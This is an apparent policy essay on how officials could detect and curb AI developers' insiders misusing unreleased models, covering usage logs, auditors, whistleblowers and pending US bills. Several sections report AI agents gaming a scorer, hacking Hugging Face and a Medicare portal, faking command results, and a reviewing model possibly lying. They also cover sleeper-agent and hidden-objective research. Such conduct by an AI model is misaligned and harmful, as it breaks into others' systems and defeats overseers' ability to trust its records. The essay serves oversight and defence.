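Officials would also have to decide which transcripts to read, and a good list of who has access to which model versions could greatly reduce that reading. Suppose insiders produce 500 of the company's 50 million transcripts a week. If officials read 1,000 at random, they have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the insiders' transcripts. But if they know that the insiders must be using a helpful-only version, which accounts for 50,000 transcripts a week, a random 1,000 of those would contain about ten of the insiders'.

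Records can also fail by accident. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a commentary on an Anthropic risk report, describes a system through which about 50,000 people gave feedback on the company's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the software that was supposed to catch requests related to biological weapons never ran on that system. Someone had used a setting meant for internal tests, which turned off the blocking and, unintentionally, the flags in the log. An official who checked the log for warnings during those months would have found none and might have been reassured.

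However, Anthropic had kept the 133 million conversations and later searched them with another model. Staff then examined 62 that the search had marked as high-risk, excluding deliberate tests, and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. If the company had kept only the warnings, it could not have checked what its monitoring had missed.

### Objections to relying on these records

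Reports on computing may miss the hidden software progress that Stix and colleagues fear. A mild example may already exist. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a summary by Globaia. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. But it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, so an official who watched only the size of training runs would have missed the change.

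A compute report that listed internal use separately might have done better. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps researchers, and that AI runs on chips the company could have used for something else. But efficiency gains make chip counts harder to interpret. If new software let each chip run thirty agents instead of ten, the 20,000 unexplained chips in the worked example could run 600,000 agents. Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their measures record automation that has already happened, when officials may have little opportunity to respond.

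Developers will object that the records contain trade secrets. Chan and colleagues rate information about how a company divides its computing as highly sensitive, because a rival could learn from it how much capacity the company has and how productive its research is. In 2024, many companies stopped disclosing how much computing their main training runs used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that secrets could leak when staff move between a regulator and competing firms.

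Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry. Combined totals would protect secrets but also help hide exploitation. If one of five equally large developers raised the share of its chips used internally from 8% to 18%, the industry-wide share would rise by only two percentage points, and officials would not know which company to ask.

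Usage records also raise a privacy problem because they contain what employees write. Staff may ask a model for help with a complaint about their manager, a medical worry or a letter to a lawyer. An agency could routinely receive brief records and ask for the text only when something looked wrong. This would protect most employees' privacy, but officials would probably miss a head of public affairs asking a model for advice on legislators, since nothing in the brief record would look unusual.

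The most serious objection is still that a company's leaders control its logs, including how long it keeps them and who is exempt from logging. Records can be incomplete or false, and officials would need auditors, whistleblowers or another independent source to detect this. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting alone is not enough and that its value depends on how well regulators can assess what they receive.

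A duty to keep records would still make exploitation harder to hide. An executive who could otherwise use the model privately and say nothing would have to keep his sessions out of the log. He would usually need an engineer's help to do that, unless the model could alter the log for him. In case C, where one person might otherwise act alone, involving an engineer would mean that two people knew.

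## How could anyone tell that a developer's reports are true?

Suppose a chief executive has used an unreleased model to read a senator's email, and his company's next summary of internal risks is due in California. His staff write the summary, and he can approve it or have them change it. He may not need to change anything if they don't know about his project.

A company can also be honestly mistaken about its own models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the July break-in while its agents were carrying it out. If an official had asked that week whether OpenAI's internal models were attacking anyone, an honest employee would have said no.

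An overseer therefore needs evidence that doesn't pass through the company's leaders. It could come from outsiders who work in the company or audit it, from investigators who arrive after something has gone wrong, or from employees who decide to talk.

### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as the sort of group he had in mind. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and how the finished models behave. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

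Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Two months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed that legislation cover both audits and embedded evaluators, so that companies could no longer treat them as a favour.

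Evaluators who are always in the building have an advantage over annual auditors, since they might hear that three people have unusual permissions. How much more they learn depends on what "employee-like" access means. Most employees can't open the chief executive's conversations with a model, and neither could an evaluator with an ordinary engineer's access. It also depends on the evaluators' remit, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes as access to Anthropic's safety practices. That may not cover an executive's secret trading fund.

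Amodei, who is one of the people the evaluators would have to watch, compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But bank supervisors work for public agencies and have a legal right to the bank's records. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets its funding from fees those banks pay, yet no bank can choose or dismiss its examiners. Under a voluntary commitment, the company chooses its evaluators and can ask them to leave.

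An outside review can depend heavily on the company's honesty. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR still had to assume good faith about many of Anthropic's claims, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

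### Audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

Illinois has made outside checks compulsory through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Large developers must publish a safety framework much like California's, including a section on internal use, and have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

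The developer retains the auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An auditor who embarrasses the developer may lose its business. But the Illinois act does set requirements for the auditor's access, for keeping records, and for reporting and publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

An audit's scope may be a bigger problem than who pays for it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows California's definitions, which leave out covert trading and political persuasion. An honest auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company whose chief executive was doing both. Proposals for private audits have a similar focus. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) deals with companies' safety and security practices.

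An audit of those practices might still reveal exploitation indirectly. Suppose a developer's framework requires two people to approve any use of a helpful-only version. The auditor compares the list of approvals with the access log and finds three users who had no approval. She may have no authority to ask what they were doing, but she can record that the company broke its own rule, and someone else can follow up.

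Amodei thinks the White House accord of 29 September 2026 advocates steps similar to those he proposes. But because the accord is voluntary, a company that disliked its external auditor's questions could presumably hire a different auditor, and the auditor would have no legal right to see the company's records or tell the government about them.

Congress dealt with a similar conflict of interest in financial accounting after the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved its accounts, collapsed in 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors, instead of management, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. AI developers could do the same. This safeguard would help if a few executives were exploiting a model without the board's knowledge, but much less if the board approved of what they were doing or its members owed their seats to the chief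 executive.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best public example of outsiders reconstructing events inside a developer. It shows what a few people can establish from a company's internal records, although it covers what OpenAI's models did, and nobody suspected OpenAI's leaders of ordering the attack.

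Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because their drafts had pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised in a shared software store. These made up more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning each agent wrote out as it worked. The investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

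The investigators used this to work out who did what and, to a large extent, why. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test that included many impossible tasks. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and one of them started the main message board on 8 July to ask for help. On 10 July another agent found working credentials for Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The transcripts did not include the times of individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

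They also tested whether OpenAI had given them everything. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

An auditor looking for exploitation could use the same method, for example by choosing hours of computing from a cloud company's bills and looking for matching entries in the developer's usage log. This would probably reveal that a whole team's records were missing. It would be much worse at finding one executive's deleted sessions. If 1% of the entries are missing, a random check of 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one gap:

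1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If 0.01% are missing, the chance is about 1%.

### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the quality of its own inquiry, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising the company's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not investigate either.

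They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. They also could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the activity, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, accounting for roughly 5% of the agents. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis.

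Some of the records were also false. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. By 19 July, however, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the messages a day later. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in any important way, but could not be sure. Insiders in case C, with a model that is good at hacking, might have the same opportunity to alter records and a stronger reason to do so. In an October 2026 post, METR argues that companies should treat the tools that record AI systems' actions as critical to security. Those tools would need protection from executives as well as agents.

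OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction, but says it stands by its conclusions.

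One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. This commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return for more data.

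Both are probably right about this case, but a case against a company's leaders would go differently. OpenAI had reason to invite outsiders, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and OpenAI needed to know why its agents had done it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. A chief executive who had ordered a break-in would have no such reason to invite outsiders. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. This would work well for models that misbehave, but if the suspects ran the company, the proposal would need to include a legal power to investigate without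 the company's consent.

### Employees who might talk

Employees can see how a developer uses its models in the course of their work, without needing permission to look. A junior engineer who sees that a model has access to a brokerage account may know more than any auditor, and the law can make it safer for her to report it.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts or company rules to silence the employees it covers. These employees can report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee every month what they are doing about the report. Officers and directors see these reports every quarter, except for reports in which the employee has accused them. The protection is narrow, though, and the engineer who saw the brokerage account may not qualify for it.

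Illinois also requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees, whatever their job, and let them report any violation of federal law committed while developing or using AI. They could also report a company's failure to respond to a serious danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would cover reports of a company hacking a senator's email, or trading on a model's forecasts if the trades broke securities law. It would probably not cover reports of lawful lobbying with an unreleased model, however much influence the company gained from it.

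Confidentiality agreements can discourage people from speaking up even when the law protects them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who proposed transparency measures later that year, refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Developers have good reasons to protect technical secrets, and an employee may not know which information is legitimately secret. Federal trade secret law lets people disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but that protection doesn't cover an engineer who is uneasy about something legal.

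Whistleblowing also depends on how many people know. Suppose that each person who knows about a project has the same independent chance q of reporting it. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses two invented values of q, a lower one for staff who fear for their jobs and a higher one for staff with good legal protection.

| People who know | q = 5% | q = 20% |
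| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Good whistleblower protection makes it much more likely that someone will speak up when only a few people know, but it makes little difference when a hundred do. The formula overestimates the chance that someone in a small group will speak up, because a chief executive would choose three people who were unlikely to talk. It also assumes that they decide independently, but one person's silence may persuade the others that nothing is wrong.

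As AI systems take over research and security work, projects that once needed a hundred people may need ten or three. Protecting whistleblowers would then matter more for a while, because there would be fewer witnesses. In case C, a single person might do everything, leaving no whistleblower to protect.

### Finding a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is especially hard to check for, because the developer could describe its tests truthfully and the model could pass all of them. A test shows how a model behaves in one situation. A secretly loyal model could behave properly in nearly every situation and act on its loyalty only when it had a good chance to help the person it served. The tester doesn't know who that person is or what such a chance would look like. Detecting the loyalty is harder still if the model is good at recognising tests.

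Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 might have seen nothing wrong.

Auditors seem to do better when they can see how a developer made the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model requests as a customer would, did not. The objective was not loyalty to a person, and nobody had tried very hard to hide it from auditors with as much access as the first three teams. Still,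 the result suggests that an agency that only tests a finished model is in the worst position to find a secret loyalty.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They want auditors to scrutinise the model, its training data and the code that trained it, and they want several independent groups to try to make the model misbehave. To stop anyone from inserting a loyalty in the first place, they recommend that developers train the AI systems that do research to refuse to help with it, and have security strong enough to constrain senior executives. This might mean that even the chief executive could not change a training run without approval from people in other teams.

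The executive would then need accomplices or a way round the controls, and embedded evaluators who watched the training might notice either. An annual auditor would have to find the evidence afterwards, in far more data than people can read, so she would need AI to help her. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows the danger of using a model from the company she is auditing. If that model shared the loyalty, it might steer her away from the evidence, so another developer's model would be safer. She might also need the training records of earlier models, because the loyalty could have begun several generations back.

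## Is visibility enough if the overseer cannot act?

An auditor might find a secret loyalty in an unreleased model, or an official might learn from a usage record that an executive has been planning a campaign against a senator. Such a discovery takes away the executive's privacy, but someone still has to make him stop.

The people who act on what visibility reveals need not be officials. The best case for relying on visibility alone is that exposure would prompt customers, employees, investors, rivals and voters to act, and that ordinary law would punish much of what they uncovered.

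### Publicity and ordinary law

Developers are sensitive to this kind of pressure because customers can often switch to a rival's model and good engineers can easily find other work. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often make meaningful improvements once problems with a released system become visible. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms after Vox reported them, although no agency had told it to.

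Pollution reporting provides better evidence. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report the toxic chemicals they release, under a law that sets no limit on the amounts. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies' share prices fell when the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Investors had apparently put pressure on these companies without a regulator's help.

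Ordinary law also covers much of this conduct. In case C, reading a senator's email without permission is a federal crime whether a person or a model does it. In case A, securities law punishes insiders who trade on stolen or confidential information, and a company that hid such a scheme from investors might be committing fraud. Antitrust law could apply if a dominant developer used a hidden model to shut out competitors. An agency with no powers of its own could still pass what it knew to a prosecutor.

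Publicity matters most where the law restricts companies least. Case B, the covert campaign to persuade voters, may be largely legal, since federal lobbying law generally doesn't require companies to disclose what they spend on persuading the public. Exposure would still ruin both the campaign and any lawful trading on a model's forecasts in case A.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied why some disclosure rules work and others don't. In their account, people must receive the information, understand it and choose differently because of it. The company must then notice their choices and have a reason to change. Disclosure works best when the information reaches people as they are making a decision, and when the company already watches what they choose.

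Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County are easy to act on. A diner sees the letter in the window while she is choosing where to eat, and the owner notices if she walks on. (The grades' effect on health is less certain. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader disputed this in 2019.) The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 were hard to act on, because people learned that the danger had risen but not what to do about it.

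A report on a developer's internal use of its models is closer to the terrorism alert, because most people wouldn't know how to respond to it. Most customers choose a model for its price and quality, and a table of access permissions wouldn't tell them whether to cancel a subscription. They might act on a plain statement that the chief executive had used a model against a senator, but no company would write one. For publicity to work, a journalist, an auditor or an official therefore has to turn the records into something people can act on.

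Confidential reports make this harder. California keeps its summaries of internal-use risks out of public records, so customers, staff and voters don't see them and can't act on them. The only reader is an official in the Office of Emergency Services, who has no power to order a developer to stop. If case B somehow appeared in a summary, the official would learn of a campaign that was probably legal and might not be free to tell the voters it targeted. There are good reasons for secrecy, but an agency that accepts it gives up most of the pressure that publicity could provide and needs official powers to replace that pressure.

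Fox (2007) argues in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* that an institution may have to explain itself, which he calls answerability, without facing any sanction or having to repair the harm. He adds that if transparency works through shame, it may have little effect on the shameless. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI companies in *Who Can Say No?*, arguing that a record of who made a decision gives only answerability unless it can lead to a correction or a penalty. They write that at most laboratories today, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

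The recommended first step is still publication, because a company can do it alone, without waiting for a contract or a law. Each company would name the person responsible for each important decision and report how many decisions changed after someone objected. It would also have to show that it had used or tested its power to stop a system, or admit that it had not.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

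A company can withdraw a commitment that everyone can read. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and pledged to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. If Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it would no longer promise to pause.

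A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Anthropic also made the change openly. This disclosure was partly effective, because outsiders could compare the two versions and criticise the new one. But they had no way to make Anthropic keep the old one.

California law would not have helped much. SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but a developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change. The promise would bind more firmly if a regulator had to approve the change, or if the law set minimum commitments that no company could remove.

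### What powers an overseer might hold

The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would create similar or stronger powers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend internal use of a model, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict a model or shut it down.

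| Power | Who has it, or would have it | Does it reach internal use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand documents and answers | Federal Trade Commission; European Commission | Yes in the US; in the EU, only if the AI Act covers internal use |
| Test the model | European Commission | Only if the AI Act covers internal use |
| Fine a company for a missing or false report | California's attorney general; European Commission | Yes, where the law requires a report on internal use |
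| Prosecute individuals | Prosecutors, under ordinary criminal law | Yes, if the use is a crime |
| Block a release | The US government, under Anthropic's proposal | No, public release only |
| Withdraw a model from the market | European Commission | No, public release only |
| Shut down a commercial model | Homeland Security, under the AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, if the company has never offered the model to anyone else |
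| Suspend an internal use | Commerce, under the FRONTIER Act | Yes |

A government that can control only public release could make private exploitation easier. If it blocks the release of a model that is good at hacking, the public is safer from criminals who would have used it, but the developer's insiders have the model to themselves for longer. A government that blocks a release would need to restrict or at least watch internal use at the same time.

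### Fines and revenue

SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for supplying false information or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the main rules.

To compare these, suppose a hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and the daily penalties in the two bills run for 30 days.

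| Penalty | Maximum | Share of annual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of reporting duties | $30 million | 0.06% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary breach | $60 million | 0.12% |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $300 million | 0.6% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, breach of an emergency order | $600 million | 1.2% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% |

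The developer takes in about $95,000 a minute, enough to cover California's maximum fine of $1 million in under 11 minutes and the EU's, roughly $1.5 billion, in about 11 days. The deterrence formula, p = G/(G + S), gives the chance of being fined needed to deter a violation, where G is the gain and S is the fine. For a secret project worth $100 million, that chance would be about 99% with the California fine and a little over 6% with the EU fine.

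Even this comparison may overstate how well fines deter an executive who exploits a model, because the company pays the fine and he may keep the profit. SB 53 also penalises failures to report and to follow a framework, but the act doesn't require developers to report covert trading, so they wouldn't be fined for leaving it out. Fines are more useful when the board doesn't know about the project, because a large fine gives directors a reason to watch their chief executive.

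Fines based on a percentage of revenue work badly for a company with no sales. If Safe Superintelligence broke the EU's rules before it had any revenue, the €15 million minimum would apply, which is roughly 0.2% of the $8 billion it has reportedly raised.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Enforcement also depends on when an overseer learns what happened. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

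In this case the agent misbehaved, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to want access to the portal. Even so, a foreign government's chance to investigate or protect its system depended on when an American company told it. An executive who had sent the agent there would have had a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

California's 15-day deadline probably would not have applied, because SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so if the episode counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it was one. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, but it exempts incidents during structured testing. Under both bills, the report would go to officials in Washington, and nobody would be required to tell Australia.

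A deadline would still help, because it gives officials a definite rule to enforce. If a company says it learned of an incident on Monday, investigators can check its messages and logs for earlier warnings. Without a deadline, a company that reports slowly may not have broken any rule.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and antitrust law, can already demand records of how AI companies use their models internally. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had been under way for weeks.

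The FTC can compel testimony and documents when it suspects a violation. It can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, without suspecting any of them. The second power avoids one of the problems Kwon and Casper describe, which is that regulators need to know which systems exist before they can ask about them. The agency could order every large developer to list its unreleased models, who can use them and what for.

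An inquiry may be slow, though. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships, and its staff published their report a year later. An inquiry at that pace could begin after insiders had started using a model and end after several later models had replaced it.

The FTC is also limited to acting against unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair methods of competition. It could be deceptive for a developer to assure customers that two people must approve every use of its helpful-only version while its executives secretly exempt themselves. Using the model to steal a competitor's secrets might be unfair competition. A covert campaign against a bill would be much harder to fit into either category, since it deceives voters, who need not be buying anything. Openly rewriting a promise, as Anthropic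 did, would not usually count as deception.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later violates it. These penalties can be large, but they can come years after the order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, to settle claims that it had broken a privacy order the FTC issued in 2012.

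### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. A forum commentary, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, calls it a visibility bill with "a big stick attached". Both the visibility provisions and the stick apply to internal use.

Every three months, large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They would need the department's agreement to choose another schedule, whereas in California they need only inform the state. The department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not rewrite its framework as freely as Anthropic rewrote its pledge.

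The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the government. These organisations would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so management could not soften it first. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that an organisation that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

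The Secretary could then issue an emergency order, which the FRONTIER Act allows to be limited to particular people, purposes or means of access. In principle, the Secretary could forbid a chief executive to use a model for cyber operations while letting the security team continue to repair software with it. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The executive would therefore be personally at risk, whereas a fine on his company might not affect him.

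However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk keeps California's thresholds for harm and would exclude cases A and B for the same reasons. It improves on California's definition in case C because it covers help with a "cyber weapon" even if a human supervises the model throughout. An executive might face an emergency order for keeping a model that could attack power grids, but probably not for reading a senator's email, which ordinary criminal law would cover.

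Another gap concerns companies like Safe Superintelligence. The emergency power covers any developer that has trained a frontier model, even one with no product. But quarterly summaries are due only from companies that have had more than $50 million in revenue over the last three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The Secretary could therefore stop a dangerous internal use at a company that was not required to send him these summaries of its internal use, though the company would still have to report critical safety incidents.

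Employees might fill some of that gap, but the FRONTIER Act may have dropped a provision that would encourage them to do so. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft Great American AI Act, from which the bill developed, protected whistleblowers. The sponsors' section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such protection. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, including those of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue companies that failed to file them.

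### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on the same day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that each developer would have to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down its models, and that the developer, not the government, would carry out any order to do so. Officials could then check that it had complied, for example by inspecting the site.

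Some of these powers would be very useful against exploitation. Homeland Security could compel documents and sworn testimony. A developer that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, so an executive could not legally delete the evidence.

The bill seems to miss unreleased models. It covers companies that make a model available to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model that only staff have used meets neither condition. The Secretary must update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and must consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance military or cyber capabilities. The updated definitions might therefore include internal models, but the bill doesn't require this.

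The events that allow the Secretary to issue an order are even less suited to exploitation. They include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or causing great harm through unintended conduct. In cases A, B and C, the model does what its user wants. If an executive told a model to attack a senator's mail server and it obeyed, the executive would not have lost control of it, so the Secretary could not issue an order under the bill unless the model also did one of the listed things. The bill also exempts incidents during testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, though lawyers could argue about whether the exemption still applied once the agents had left the test environment.

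Neither bill seems close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee in September. The Kill Switch Act gained another sponsor on 19 October, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas, but Lau and colleagues report that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take work away from them.

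### Error, delay and political abuse

An official who can stop a company from using a model will sometimes stop a good use, such as a search for software flaws that the company meant to repair. Suppose that one in 1,000 internal projects is exploitation, and that officials always recognise it but also wrongly suspect 2% of innocent projects. Of every 1,000 projects, they would suspect about 21, and 20 of those would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but exploitation is probably rare, so most suspicions would be mistaken unless officials were extremely accurate. This is a reason to let officials ask questions freely but make it harder for them to issue orders.

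Orders to suspend a model can also do harm by delaying work. Staff may be using the model for safety research or to repair the company's own systems, and competitors at home and abroad would keep working. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the rules require.

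The dates don't support the concern, reported in Reason, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, although the sponsors later cited the attack as an example. Thierer's other objections don't depend on the bill's timing.

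Political abuse is the most serious worry, because a president could use a safety power to punish a company he disliked. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has already gained an informal power over releases, partly through the export controls it imposed on Anthropic's models in June. The centre, a liberal think tank, imagines a president who holds back one company's model but lets a competitor release its own because his family has invested in it. A president could do as much damage by never using the power against a friendly company.

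The centre still thinks the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model. It proposes making restrictions temporary, disclosing them, letting courts review them and perhaps allowing Congress to override them. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly compare AI oversight with stock exchanges, which halt trading when price moves pass a preset limit. Rules written in calm periods leave less room for panic or favouritism. LawAI also wants the government's response powers in place before the next major incident, and argues that the necessary institutions take years to build.

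The FRONTIER Act contains many of these protections. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. Congress would receive every order within three days. The Kill Switch Act has weaker protections. It requires a report to Congress and allows a company to go to court, but sets no expiration date for orders.

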